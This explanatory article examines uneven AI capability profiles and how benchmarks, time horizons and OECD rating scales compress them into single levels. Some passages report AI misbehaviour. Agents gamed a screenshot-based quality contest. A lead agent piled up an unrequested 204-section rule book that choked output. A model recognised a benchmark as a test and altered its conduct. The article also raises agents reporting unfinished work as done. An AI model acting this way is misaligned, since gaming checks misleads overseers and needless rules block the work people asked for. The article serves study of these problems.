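# Uneven AI capabilities and the risk of summarising them in a single level

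## What are a jagged capability profile and a single-level summary?

The strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach expert level on some hard tasks but fail at others that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. A few months later, The Indian Express reports, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

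Scales written for policymakers often compress results like these into one grade, score or level. People do the same in everyday talk with phrases such as "PhD-level intelligence", which The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says is routinely used to describe current systems. Nobody could work out the repair-shop answer from that phrase. We need a few terms to describe what such a summary leaves out and when the omission matters.

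### From test results to one level

The data usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. GSM8K, for instance, contains more than eight thousand elementary-school math word problems, while FrontierMath contains hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics. The score is usually the share of problems a system gets right.

A capability profile lists a system's results separately for each domain or type of task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) profiles several AI systems on eight dimensions of cognition. The strongest dimensions include semantic memory (knowledge of general facts), language and social cognition. The weakest include action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). A system's peak is its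 strongest domain, which here is somewhere around memory and language. Its floor is its lowest level across the domains considered, which here is its level in planning or one of the other weak dimensions.

A capability profile depends on which domains someone chooses to include. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which tries to define artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), uses ten cognitive domains from a theory of human intelligence and finds a highly uneven profile. A list of practical skills would look quite different. One American catalogue of work activities has 232 entries, and a European catalogue of skills has about 14,000. A short list can hide a dangerous strength inside a broad category, and a list of 14,000 is too long to read, so a profile is also a summary, though it leaves out less than a single level does.

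A single level gives the whole system, or AI in general, one overall grade or number. The aggregation rule is the method used to combine the results, such as taking the average, the lowest or the highest. The workplace paper also combines its eight dimensions into one overall level per system, and two of Google's Gemini 3 models lead on that measure. The single level ranks the systems fairly well here because they have similar strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in how well they perform overall. But it doesn't show that almost all of them are weak at planning.

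Single-level summaries are more of a problem when models tie. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that the leading models all scored 62 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as long as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was not run at its most expensive setting. The same review describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but surprisingly bad at working out what its user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement, but a buyer would want to know it and could not learn it from the score.

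Judging whether a score is high or low also requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found systems up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A comparison with the general public would presumably give a different figure. The repair-shop story had no baseline. The newspaper wrote that most people would find the question laughably simple, which is plausible but still a guess until somebody asks a large number of people.

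### How the idea got its name

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for low-level perception, so a computer could excel at things people find hard and struggle with things people do without thinking. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of jaggedness with the paradox, then turns to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

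The word "jagged", in this sense, dates from September 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI help improved the work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Their "frontier" is the border between what AI can and can't do, and "jagged" means that two tasks of seemingly equal difficulty may lie on opposite sides of it. Moravec's paradox had offered a rule of thumb about where machines would be weak (seeing, moving), but the consultants had no such rule to go by. The paper circulated as a draft for two and a half years before the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School (2026).

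On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media as his own coinage. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but had just wrongly answered which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs what followed. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and twenty minutes later Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

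By 2026, the word "jagged" had appeared in documents for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had more than 100 expert contributors, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report calls AI performance "jagged" and notes that AI achieves gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions but still fails at "some seemingly simple tasks", in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *AI Safety* (2026).

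### Three kinds of unevenness

People use the one word for at least three different things, and they show up differently in a profile.

The most familiar kind of unevenness is between domains. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on 155 open scientific questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Both models are now old, and a count of ideas is a rough proxy for creativity, but the results illustrate how two strong systems can excel in different fields. Karpathy has since offered a partial explanation for the larger gaps between domains, summarised in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding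 and math but choke on casual questions*. Developers can train a model hard where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but have much less to train against in writing or consulting. A capability profile is meant to show this kind of unevenness.

Systems also differ between short and long tasks. Researchers express this as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The International AI Safety Report said at the start of 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Systems have improved a lot since then. In November 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick described a research paper on business registrations that Fable 5.2 had produced with less than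 an hour of his own time, and that he thought would have taken people months. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because every criticism led to a new analysis and nothing was cut. He had also asked for a preregistered study (one whose methods are on public record before the results come in), but the plans stayed in the project's own files. He concluded that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors" but about things like taste and judgment, which are harder to describe. This is the experience of one professor, though a very experienced one, with a handful of projects. A profile shows this kind of unevenness only if its compiler sorts the tasks by length, since a single entry for "coding" combines five-minute jobs with five-week ones.

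Performance can also differ between near-identical versions of a single task. The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver that takes the remark as an instruction to subtract gets 185. All the models the Apple team tested did substantially worse when the problems contained irrelevant remarks like this. In the repair-shop question, the distance is a similar distraction. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a controlled test of the same puzzle with a car wash, found that hiding the distance moved every model towards "drive". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of such traps to argue that models often have the relevant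 common sense but fail to apply it.

Even a careful profile can miss this last kind, because each entry is itself an average. One system might score 80% in mathematics by always solving four types of problem out of five. Another might get the same score by solving every problem, but only when it is worded in four ways out of five. Only the first system's users can learn which problems to avoid giving it.

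Mathur and colleagues divide the subject more finely, listing cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one or more reasoning time lowered accuracy.

### Jagged compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too, and hardly anyone is equally good at languages and algebra. Morris and colleagues account for this in their definition of jaggedness. They use the combined results of many people as the baseline, and count a system as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A system that is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task, is smooth.

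Some invented figures make this clearer. Suppose that people average 90% on a reading test and 40% on an algebra test, with about the same spread of scores on both. System A gets 95% and 45%. Its results are 50 points apart, yet it is not jagged at all, since it sits five points above people on each test. System B gets 70% on both. On paper nothing could be more even, but it falls 20 points short of people in reading and beats them by 30 in algebra, so System B is the jagged one. (A jaggedness index puts a number on the spread of such differences.)

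The definition depends on a partly arbitrary choice of baseline, average adults or experts, and doesn't easily accommodate skills that people lack altogether. It is still useful because it captures the mistake people make when they assume that an AI system's skills go together as a person's do. Karpathy observed that in humans "a lot of knowledge and problem solving capabilities are all highly correlated", growing together from birth to adulthood. An employer therefore assumes, nearly always correctly, that a brilliant mathematician can also get a car to a garage. There is much less reason to assume the same of an AI system that is brilliant at mathematics. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that competent adults notice their weak spots and make up for them, as a student does by working harder after a bad mark, and argues that AI's failures differ from people's in type as well as number.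 *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) grants that most technologies are imperfect, as people are, but argues that AI's flaws are new in being "local" and "opaque". A system can have a high error rate on tasks very similar to ones it does well, with no visible sign of where the boundary lies.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. People use a deployed system, which combines a model with an interface, settings, safeguards and often tools such as web search or a calculator. The model and the system can have quite different capability profiles.

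The claim that chatbots answer "walk" to the car question, for example, applies only to particular models, at particular settings, at a particular time. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failures typically came from smaller models, or from models with their "thinking" setting switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the puzzle no longer works, because it spread online and the models have since learned it. She may be too confident, as Wu and colleagues were still reporting in July 2026 that Gemini and DeepSeek tend to recommend walking.

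A single product name can also cover more than one model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text mode. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by its voice mode would have badly underrated it.

Tools can have the opposite effect and hide a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". Its example is retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to read, so that a system with poor memory of its own appears to remember well. Someone deciding whether to use the system may not mind, since it does the job, but the weakness matters more to someone assessing the model, because another company may use the model without the same tools. Morris and colleagues compare models without tools to people without tools, and acknowledge that this is a simplification because in practice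 both will have them. Any level or profile should therefore be labelled as describing either the model alone or the model with its tools.

### What one grade leaves out

Morris and colleagues imagine two models, one that is highly persuasive and careless with facts, and another that is good at cyberattacks and that users can easily talk out of its safeguards. Their average grades could be the same, although an election commission would worry about the first and a power grid operator about the second. Morris and colleagues also warn that even well-informed readers can see a system's strongest abilities and wrongly assume that its weakest are strong too.

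Single levels are still useful. A minister can remember one, compare it with last year's and write it into a rule, all of which is harder with a profile of even ten entries. Depending on the decision, the detail that a single level leaves out may be irrelevant or may include the one entry that should have settled the matter.

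## How uneven are the strongest AI systems now?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are still very uneven, but their weaknesses have shifted. Short trick questions are becoming a poor way to find them. The larger gaps now appear in long tasks, where errors accumulate, and in work that requires judgment, where no computer can check the answer.

A high score on one test and a low score on another don't by themselves show that an AI system's abilities are uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi lists the scores that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model got 96% on GMMLU, a broad exam in many languages, and 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 8.6%. Neither of Fable 5.2's scores comes with a score for people. If lawyers would get 90% on the legal test, Fable 5.2 is far below them, but if the marking is so strict that they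 would get 10%, it is roughly level with them. The best evidence comes from cases where a system and people took the same two tests, and there are few of those.

### Mathematics and science

The strongest AI systems perform best in mathematics. When Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, of which Astra solved all but one. Astra has since solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch has declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer be used to tell strong models apart. The benchmark score doesn't compare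 Astra with people, though presumably hardly any mathematician could match it alone.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has a firmer human baseline, since hundreds of teenagers take the same exam. In 2025, Google's system solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. That result is more than a year old, and FrontierMath has since become the more demanding test.

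Anthropic's most striking mathematical claim for Fable 5.2 is that a team of 1,000 agents (copies of the model that use tools and act by themselves) formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours with almost no human help. The Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网) covers the claim in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but formalising it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, is an enormous job. The company's first formalisation took 11 days, with a purpose-built framework and guidance from human researchers. The proof is easy to trust because a computer checks it, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how little help the agents had.

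Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, gives human scores for several tests, and R&D World reported a selection.

| Test | Task | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 93% | 81.2% (expert validators) |
| MMMU | Questions about diagrams, charts and tables | Within 0.4 points of people | Best human experts |
| PaperArena | Research questions about scientific papers | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD experts) |
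| ClockBench | Reading analog clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% |

AI scores 12 points above trained scientists on GPQA but 45 points below them on PaperArena. GPQA consists of hard questions with fixed answers, whereas PaperArena is closer to doing research. Another example in the Index is ReplicationBench, where the best systems score below 20% when they try to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers.

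Each row shows the best system on that test, so the 93% in science and the 50.1% on clocks may come from different models. The contrast still holds if the leading science models were also tested on clocks, because no model tested scored above 50.1%. The human baseline in science comes from experts, while reading a clock takes no expertise, so the two gaps between AI and people are not measured against the same group. People also misread one clock in ten, which suggests that these clocks were harder to read than ordinary wall clocks.

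All four results are older than Astra and Fable 5.2. A new model could close a 40-point gap on clocks within months, so anyone who quotes the 50.1% should give its date and shouldn't apply it to this autumn's models.

### The car-wash question

The car-wash version of the walk-or-drive puzzle needs even more care. It began as a post on the social network Mastodon, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). A user called Kevin tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four answered "walk". R&D World reports that the company Opper then put the question to 53 models, and 42 gave the same answer.

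That result is weaker than it looks. Opper's figure comes from a single run, so a model may have passed or failed by chance. Most of the 53 models listed were also presumably much weaker than the strongest available.

*The Model Says Walk* is a more careful study. In six open-source models, the stated distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car did. The project has since grown into a benchmark of 500 prompts with a preregistered analysis, so it no longer depends on one famous question. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes a category where the right answer depends on an unstated physical fact, such as the need to bring the car. Models averaged 40% in that category, though an average over several models is again a poor guide to the best one.

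A model's answer also depends on the text around the question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* investigates which part of an interview-coaching program's instructions led it to answer "drive" when every standalone model its developers tried answered "walk". In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a ten-line prompt built on STAR, a method for structuring interview answers, gave 100% accuracy, but the same method inside a 60-line prompt gave between 0% and 30%. These results come from a single puzzle, though the follow-up also cites earlier research in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

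So the car-wash result fairly describes many models in early 2026, but it's doubtful that it describes the strongest models now. Wu and colleagues found that some models still failed the puzzle in July, but it is now so famous that a right answer doesn't prove much either. The more lasting lesson is that models are sensitive to wording, since a model can get a question right and then fail the same question when the prompt is about fifty lines longer.

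### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI performance on long tasks is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of early 2025.

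The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

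In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The gap between the two follows from METR's logistic curve, on which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Mythos Preview's odds fall from 4 to 1 (an 80% success rate) on tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes to 1 to 1 (50%) on tasks of 16 hours. That is about 2.4 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. For shorter tasks, the same curve gives a 95% success rate, or odds of 19 to 1, at roughly half an hour and 99% at about four minutes.

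These last two numbers are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. But the numbers show roughly how much the horizon depends on the success rate. An official who reads "16 hours" may picture a system that can do two days of somebody's work, but if the work has to come out right nineteen times in twenty, the estimate from the same curve is half an hour.

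Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model gets better at the hardest tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't got worse at anything.

Larger changes come from the choice of tasks. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to estimate horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons were growing exponentially there too, but their lengths differed from field to field. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredth of 16 hours is about ten minutes, and a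 thousandth is about one minute. A single horizon for "AI" would therefore be badly wrong for most kinds of work.

The Mythos figures are already out of date. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon", and on 20 November METR released a new version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The report is second-hand, and the week presumably refers to the 50% success rate.

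### A hundred steps

Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that any error ruins the result. The agent's chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which a short test might not detect, therefore more than doubles the success rate on the whole job.

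Sinha and colleagues studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so that the models only had to carry out simple steps in sequence. Larger models kept going for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. Accuracy also fell as a run went on, and it fell further when the model's input contained its own earlier mistakes. This further drop was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. The mechanism is still worth knowing, although the models in the study are now obsolete and agents that work for days have far exceeded its step counts.

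The figure of 37% depends on two assumptions that real work often violates. One is that errors are independent. If they all come from a misreading at the start, they cluster in a few runs and the other runs have none. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect. The agent still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 99% of its jobs instead of 37%.

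The arithmetic also assumes that errors can't be repaired. A coding agent can run its program, see a test fail and fix the fault. If it catches nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the email back. AI is therefore better suited to long tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible, which is more often true of programming than of most office work.

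METR's data suggest that independent mistakes aren't the main cause of failure even in programming. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, whatever the error rate. With a 99% chance of success at each step, for example, the horizons would be 69 and 22 steps. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at least five, so the tasks must differ in something other than length.

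Results for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, show this more directly. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at tasks near that length, from 90 minutes to three hours, where the model should have succeeded about half the time. It succeeded in every attempt on a third of them, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have the same result on about 3% of tasks, not two thirds.

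This is about the closest like-for-like comparison in the evidence, because one agent attempted tasks of broadly one type that each took people a similar amount of time. The model was reliably good at some and bad at others. GPT-5 is old, but its results show that performance can be uneven even within a single entry of a capability profile, and that the unevenness isn't mostly luck.

### Office work that is almost finished

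AI systems fall short in a different way on computer work outside programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop through its windows, menus and buttons. Its 108 jobs run across several programs, as a professional's would, and the median job takes a person about 1.6 hours.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains the benchmark's two scores. Partial accuracy gives credit for each part of a job that the agent gets right, while binary (or strict) accuracy gives credit only when everything is right. On OSWorld 2.1, the next version of the benchmark, Fable 5.2 scores 89% on the partial measure but 55% on the strict one, according to the company figures that thezvi lists. The best earlier Claude model scored 87% and 53%.

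The finished jobs contribute 55 of the 89 points. The other 34 come from the 45% of jobs that the agent didn't finish, so on average it completed about three quarters of each of those. That much progress saves somebody time if the job is tidying a spreadsheet, but it may be worse than nothing if the job is running payroll, especially if the agent reports that it has finished.

The choice of score greatly changes the impression of the model. A summary that quotes 89% makes it sound like a nearly competent office worker, while one that quotes 55% makes it sound like a worker whose every job needs checking. Both scores accurately describe the same runs of the same model. Neither shows how the model compares with people, who also make mistakes such as forgetting attachments. The 1.6-hour figure measures how long people take, not how often they get everything right.

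Scores from different teams also need to be compared with care, because they depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets agents type commands directly into the computer as well as use the screen, whereas most of the official results come from agents that can only use the screen. A difference in scores between these two kinds of agent may come from the harness rather than the model.

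### Research inside an AI company

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so a company's own records of AI at work are a useful check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

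These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest, since a model with a horizon of a working week should do far better than 46% on tasks of two to four hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them.

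Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. The size of the gap is harder to establish. OpenAI's staff used a changing mix of models over those months, and the company estimated both the success rates and the human working times. METR's testers were unfamiliar with each task, so an hour's work for them may be a smaller job than an hour's work for an OpenAI researcher. The two sets of numbers differ in their tasks, models, timing and scoring. Even so, they are enough to show that the METR horizon is not the length of job an employer can hand over.

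OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more informative about unevenness because it compares agents within one company, using one method. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The weak programming results are surprising, since coding is supposed to be what these systems do best, but the coding tasks may have been longer or harder. The breakdown has no human success rates, so we can't tell how much of this spread people would also show.

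### Judgment and taste

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result has a proper human baseline, but the first depends on the opinion of a small group of specialists about their own field. It would be stronger evidence if they had also rated designs by human newcomers, without knowing which designs were from people and which were from models.

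Company figures suggest a similar pattern for Fable 5.2. It outscores Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, on many tests with objective answers, but Opus 5.5 scores higher on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks in which a judge assesses the finished work.

A model may also do badly on a long, open-ended test because it recognises that it is being tested. Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, asks a model to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 did badly, placing small orders, missing bulk discounts and paying 40% more for its stock. But it had recognised the benchmark, and in its reasoning it treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. Its caution may have come from bad business sense or from recognising the test, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. Models that recognise tests are a growing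 problem for evaluators.

The fullest description of the newer gaps comes from Ethan Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing. He took artificial general intelligence to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concluded that the model was "almost" there. From one instruction, it turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console with six games that worked first time. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, using the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students.

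Mollick also asked the model for an engaging website based on a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. His checks found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it had not found any of them itself, even though it had assigned other agents to criticise every word.

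凤凰网 recounts a project in which teams of agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The worlds were uneven in quality and repeated some ideas. Three teams, for example, independently made a cyclone of swirling animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They turned this into a contest in which each new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, and the teams soon learned to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and tightened the rules. By the next morning there was a rule book of 84 sections, which nobody had asked for. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and output had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick had Fable 5.2 set up a second team as outside consultants, and output recovered to more than 30 a day.

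Every rule addressed a real fault, and the agents checked their work constantly, but none of them assessed whether the checks still served the project's purpose. No ordinary benchmark would have caught this.

Mollick is one user describing projects he chose himself, with a model he had used before its public release. He compared the model with his experience of students and colleagues, not with people given the same instructions. This matters most for the rule book, because he concedes that his instruction to polish was vague and says he has seen good human organisations hamper themselves in the same way. If a human team would also have responded by writing a thick manual, the episode shows a weakness that Fable 5.2 shares with people, not jaggedness.

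## How do rating scales turn an uneven profile into one level?

Someone must choose an aggregation rule to turn uneven results like these into a single level, and that choice can matter as much as the results. For example, evaluators might rate two invented systems from 1 to 5 in the same five domains.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 3 |
| Programming | 5 | 3 |
| Writing | 4 | 3 |
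| Planning | 2 | 4 |
| Memory | 1 | 4 |
| **Average** | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| **Minimum** | 1 | 3 |
| **Maximum** | 5 | 4 |
| **Highest level met in at least three domains** | 4 | 3 |

Each system's ratings add up to 17, so both average 3.4. The last rule is a version of "most". System A reaches level 4 in three of the five domains, but System B reaches it in only two, so System B gets a 3.

System A is therefore ahead of System B, behind it or level with it, depending on the rule. Small changes to a rule can also change the ranking. If "most" means four domains instead of three, A drops to 2 and B stays at 3. If memory counts double in the average, perhaps because the system has to run for days, A drops to 3.0 and B rises to 3.5.

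Unlike the other rules, the average also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Levels are usually ranked without any defined distance between them. If the top level were considered enough of an achievement to earn 10 points instead of 5, A's average would rise to 5.4 and B's would stay at 3.4, though neither system had changed. The other three rules would still give the same levels.

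### The OECD's nine domains

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. More than 50 experts worked on them over five years. They rate AI on nine human abilities, from 1 (things AI has long been able to do) to 5 (everything people can do in that domain). The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings for the state of the art in November 2024. The last column shows how language models alone did, where the OECD gives a figure.

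| Domain | Rating | Type of system at that level | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | – |
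| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots | – |

The OECD reports its nine ratings separately, as a capability profile. But each rating is itself a single level, which experts reached by combining a lot of information.

The social interaction scale, for example, has seven dimensions, including memory of past encounters, identity and having a body. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, got a 2. It had a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. According to the full version of the OECD's scales, Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a 2. It has a body and a basic identity, but is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems. An official choosing a companion for a care home would see two equal ratings and could not learn about these differences from them.

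To earn a level, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described at that level. Under this rule, language models received a 3 for language, even though they reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* states that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. The same passage allows any particular system to lack some aspects, which only partly resolves the contradiction with the "most aspects" rule. If the experts had required all aspects, language models would presumably have received a 2.

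The same rule keeps some superhuman systems at level 2 in problem solving. Symbolic AI, an older kind of program that applies explicit logical rules, outperforms people at planning logistics and at checking whether a design meets its specification. This doesn't raise its level, because the levels describe the kinds of problem a system can solve, not how fast or accurately it solves them. A program that can only handle problems already stated in formal terms lacks most of what level 3 requires.

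The experts also combined different types of AI. They looked for the highest level at which any type performs reliably, so the published profile doesn't describe any single system that existed in 2024. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go and found strategies that surprised people, while language models were typically at 2. Symbolic AI sets the rating for problem solving, where the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at 1.

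This rule comes close to taking the maximum, but it excludes unreliable performance. For the vision scale, the experts examined 120 applications of computer vision. Half performed at level 2 and three applications performed at level 4, but the experts judged level 4 performance too unreliable and settled on level 3. A labour ministry that wants to know which human abilities some machine can already supply can sensibly look at the best reliable system in each domain. Those systems are a worse guide to jobs that need several abilities at once, and the OECD warns that narrow abilities may not combine easily into one general system.

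The profile also looks oddly flat, with all nine ratings at 2 or 3, as if AI were about as good at handling objects as at conversation. The OECD attributes this to how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the state of the art tends to land near the middle in every domain. A 3 in one domain also isn't equivalent to a 3 in another. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. On one scale, only level 5 systems will have stopped inventing facts, while on another, systems can already evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3. The average of the nine ratings, 2.4, therefore means very little, and the flat profile isn't evidence that AI's capabilities are even.

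### Two out of five, and a gold medal

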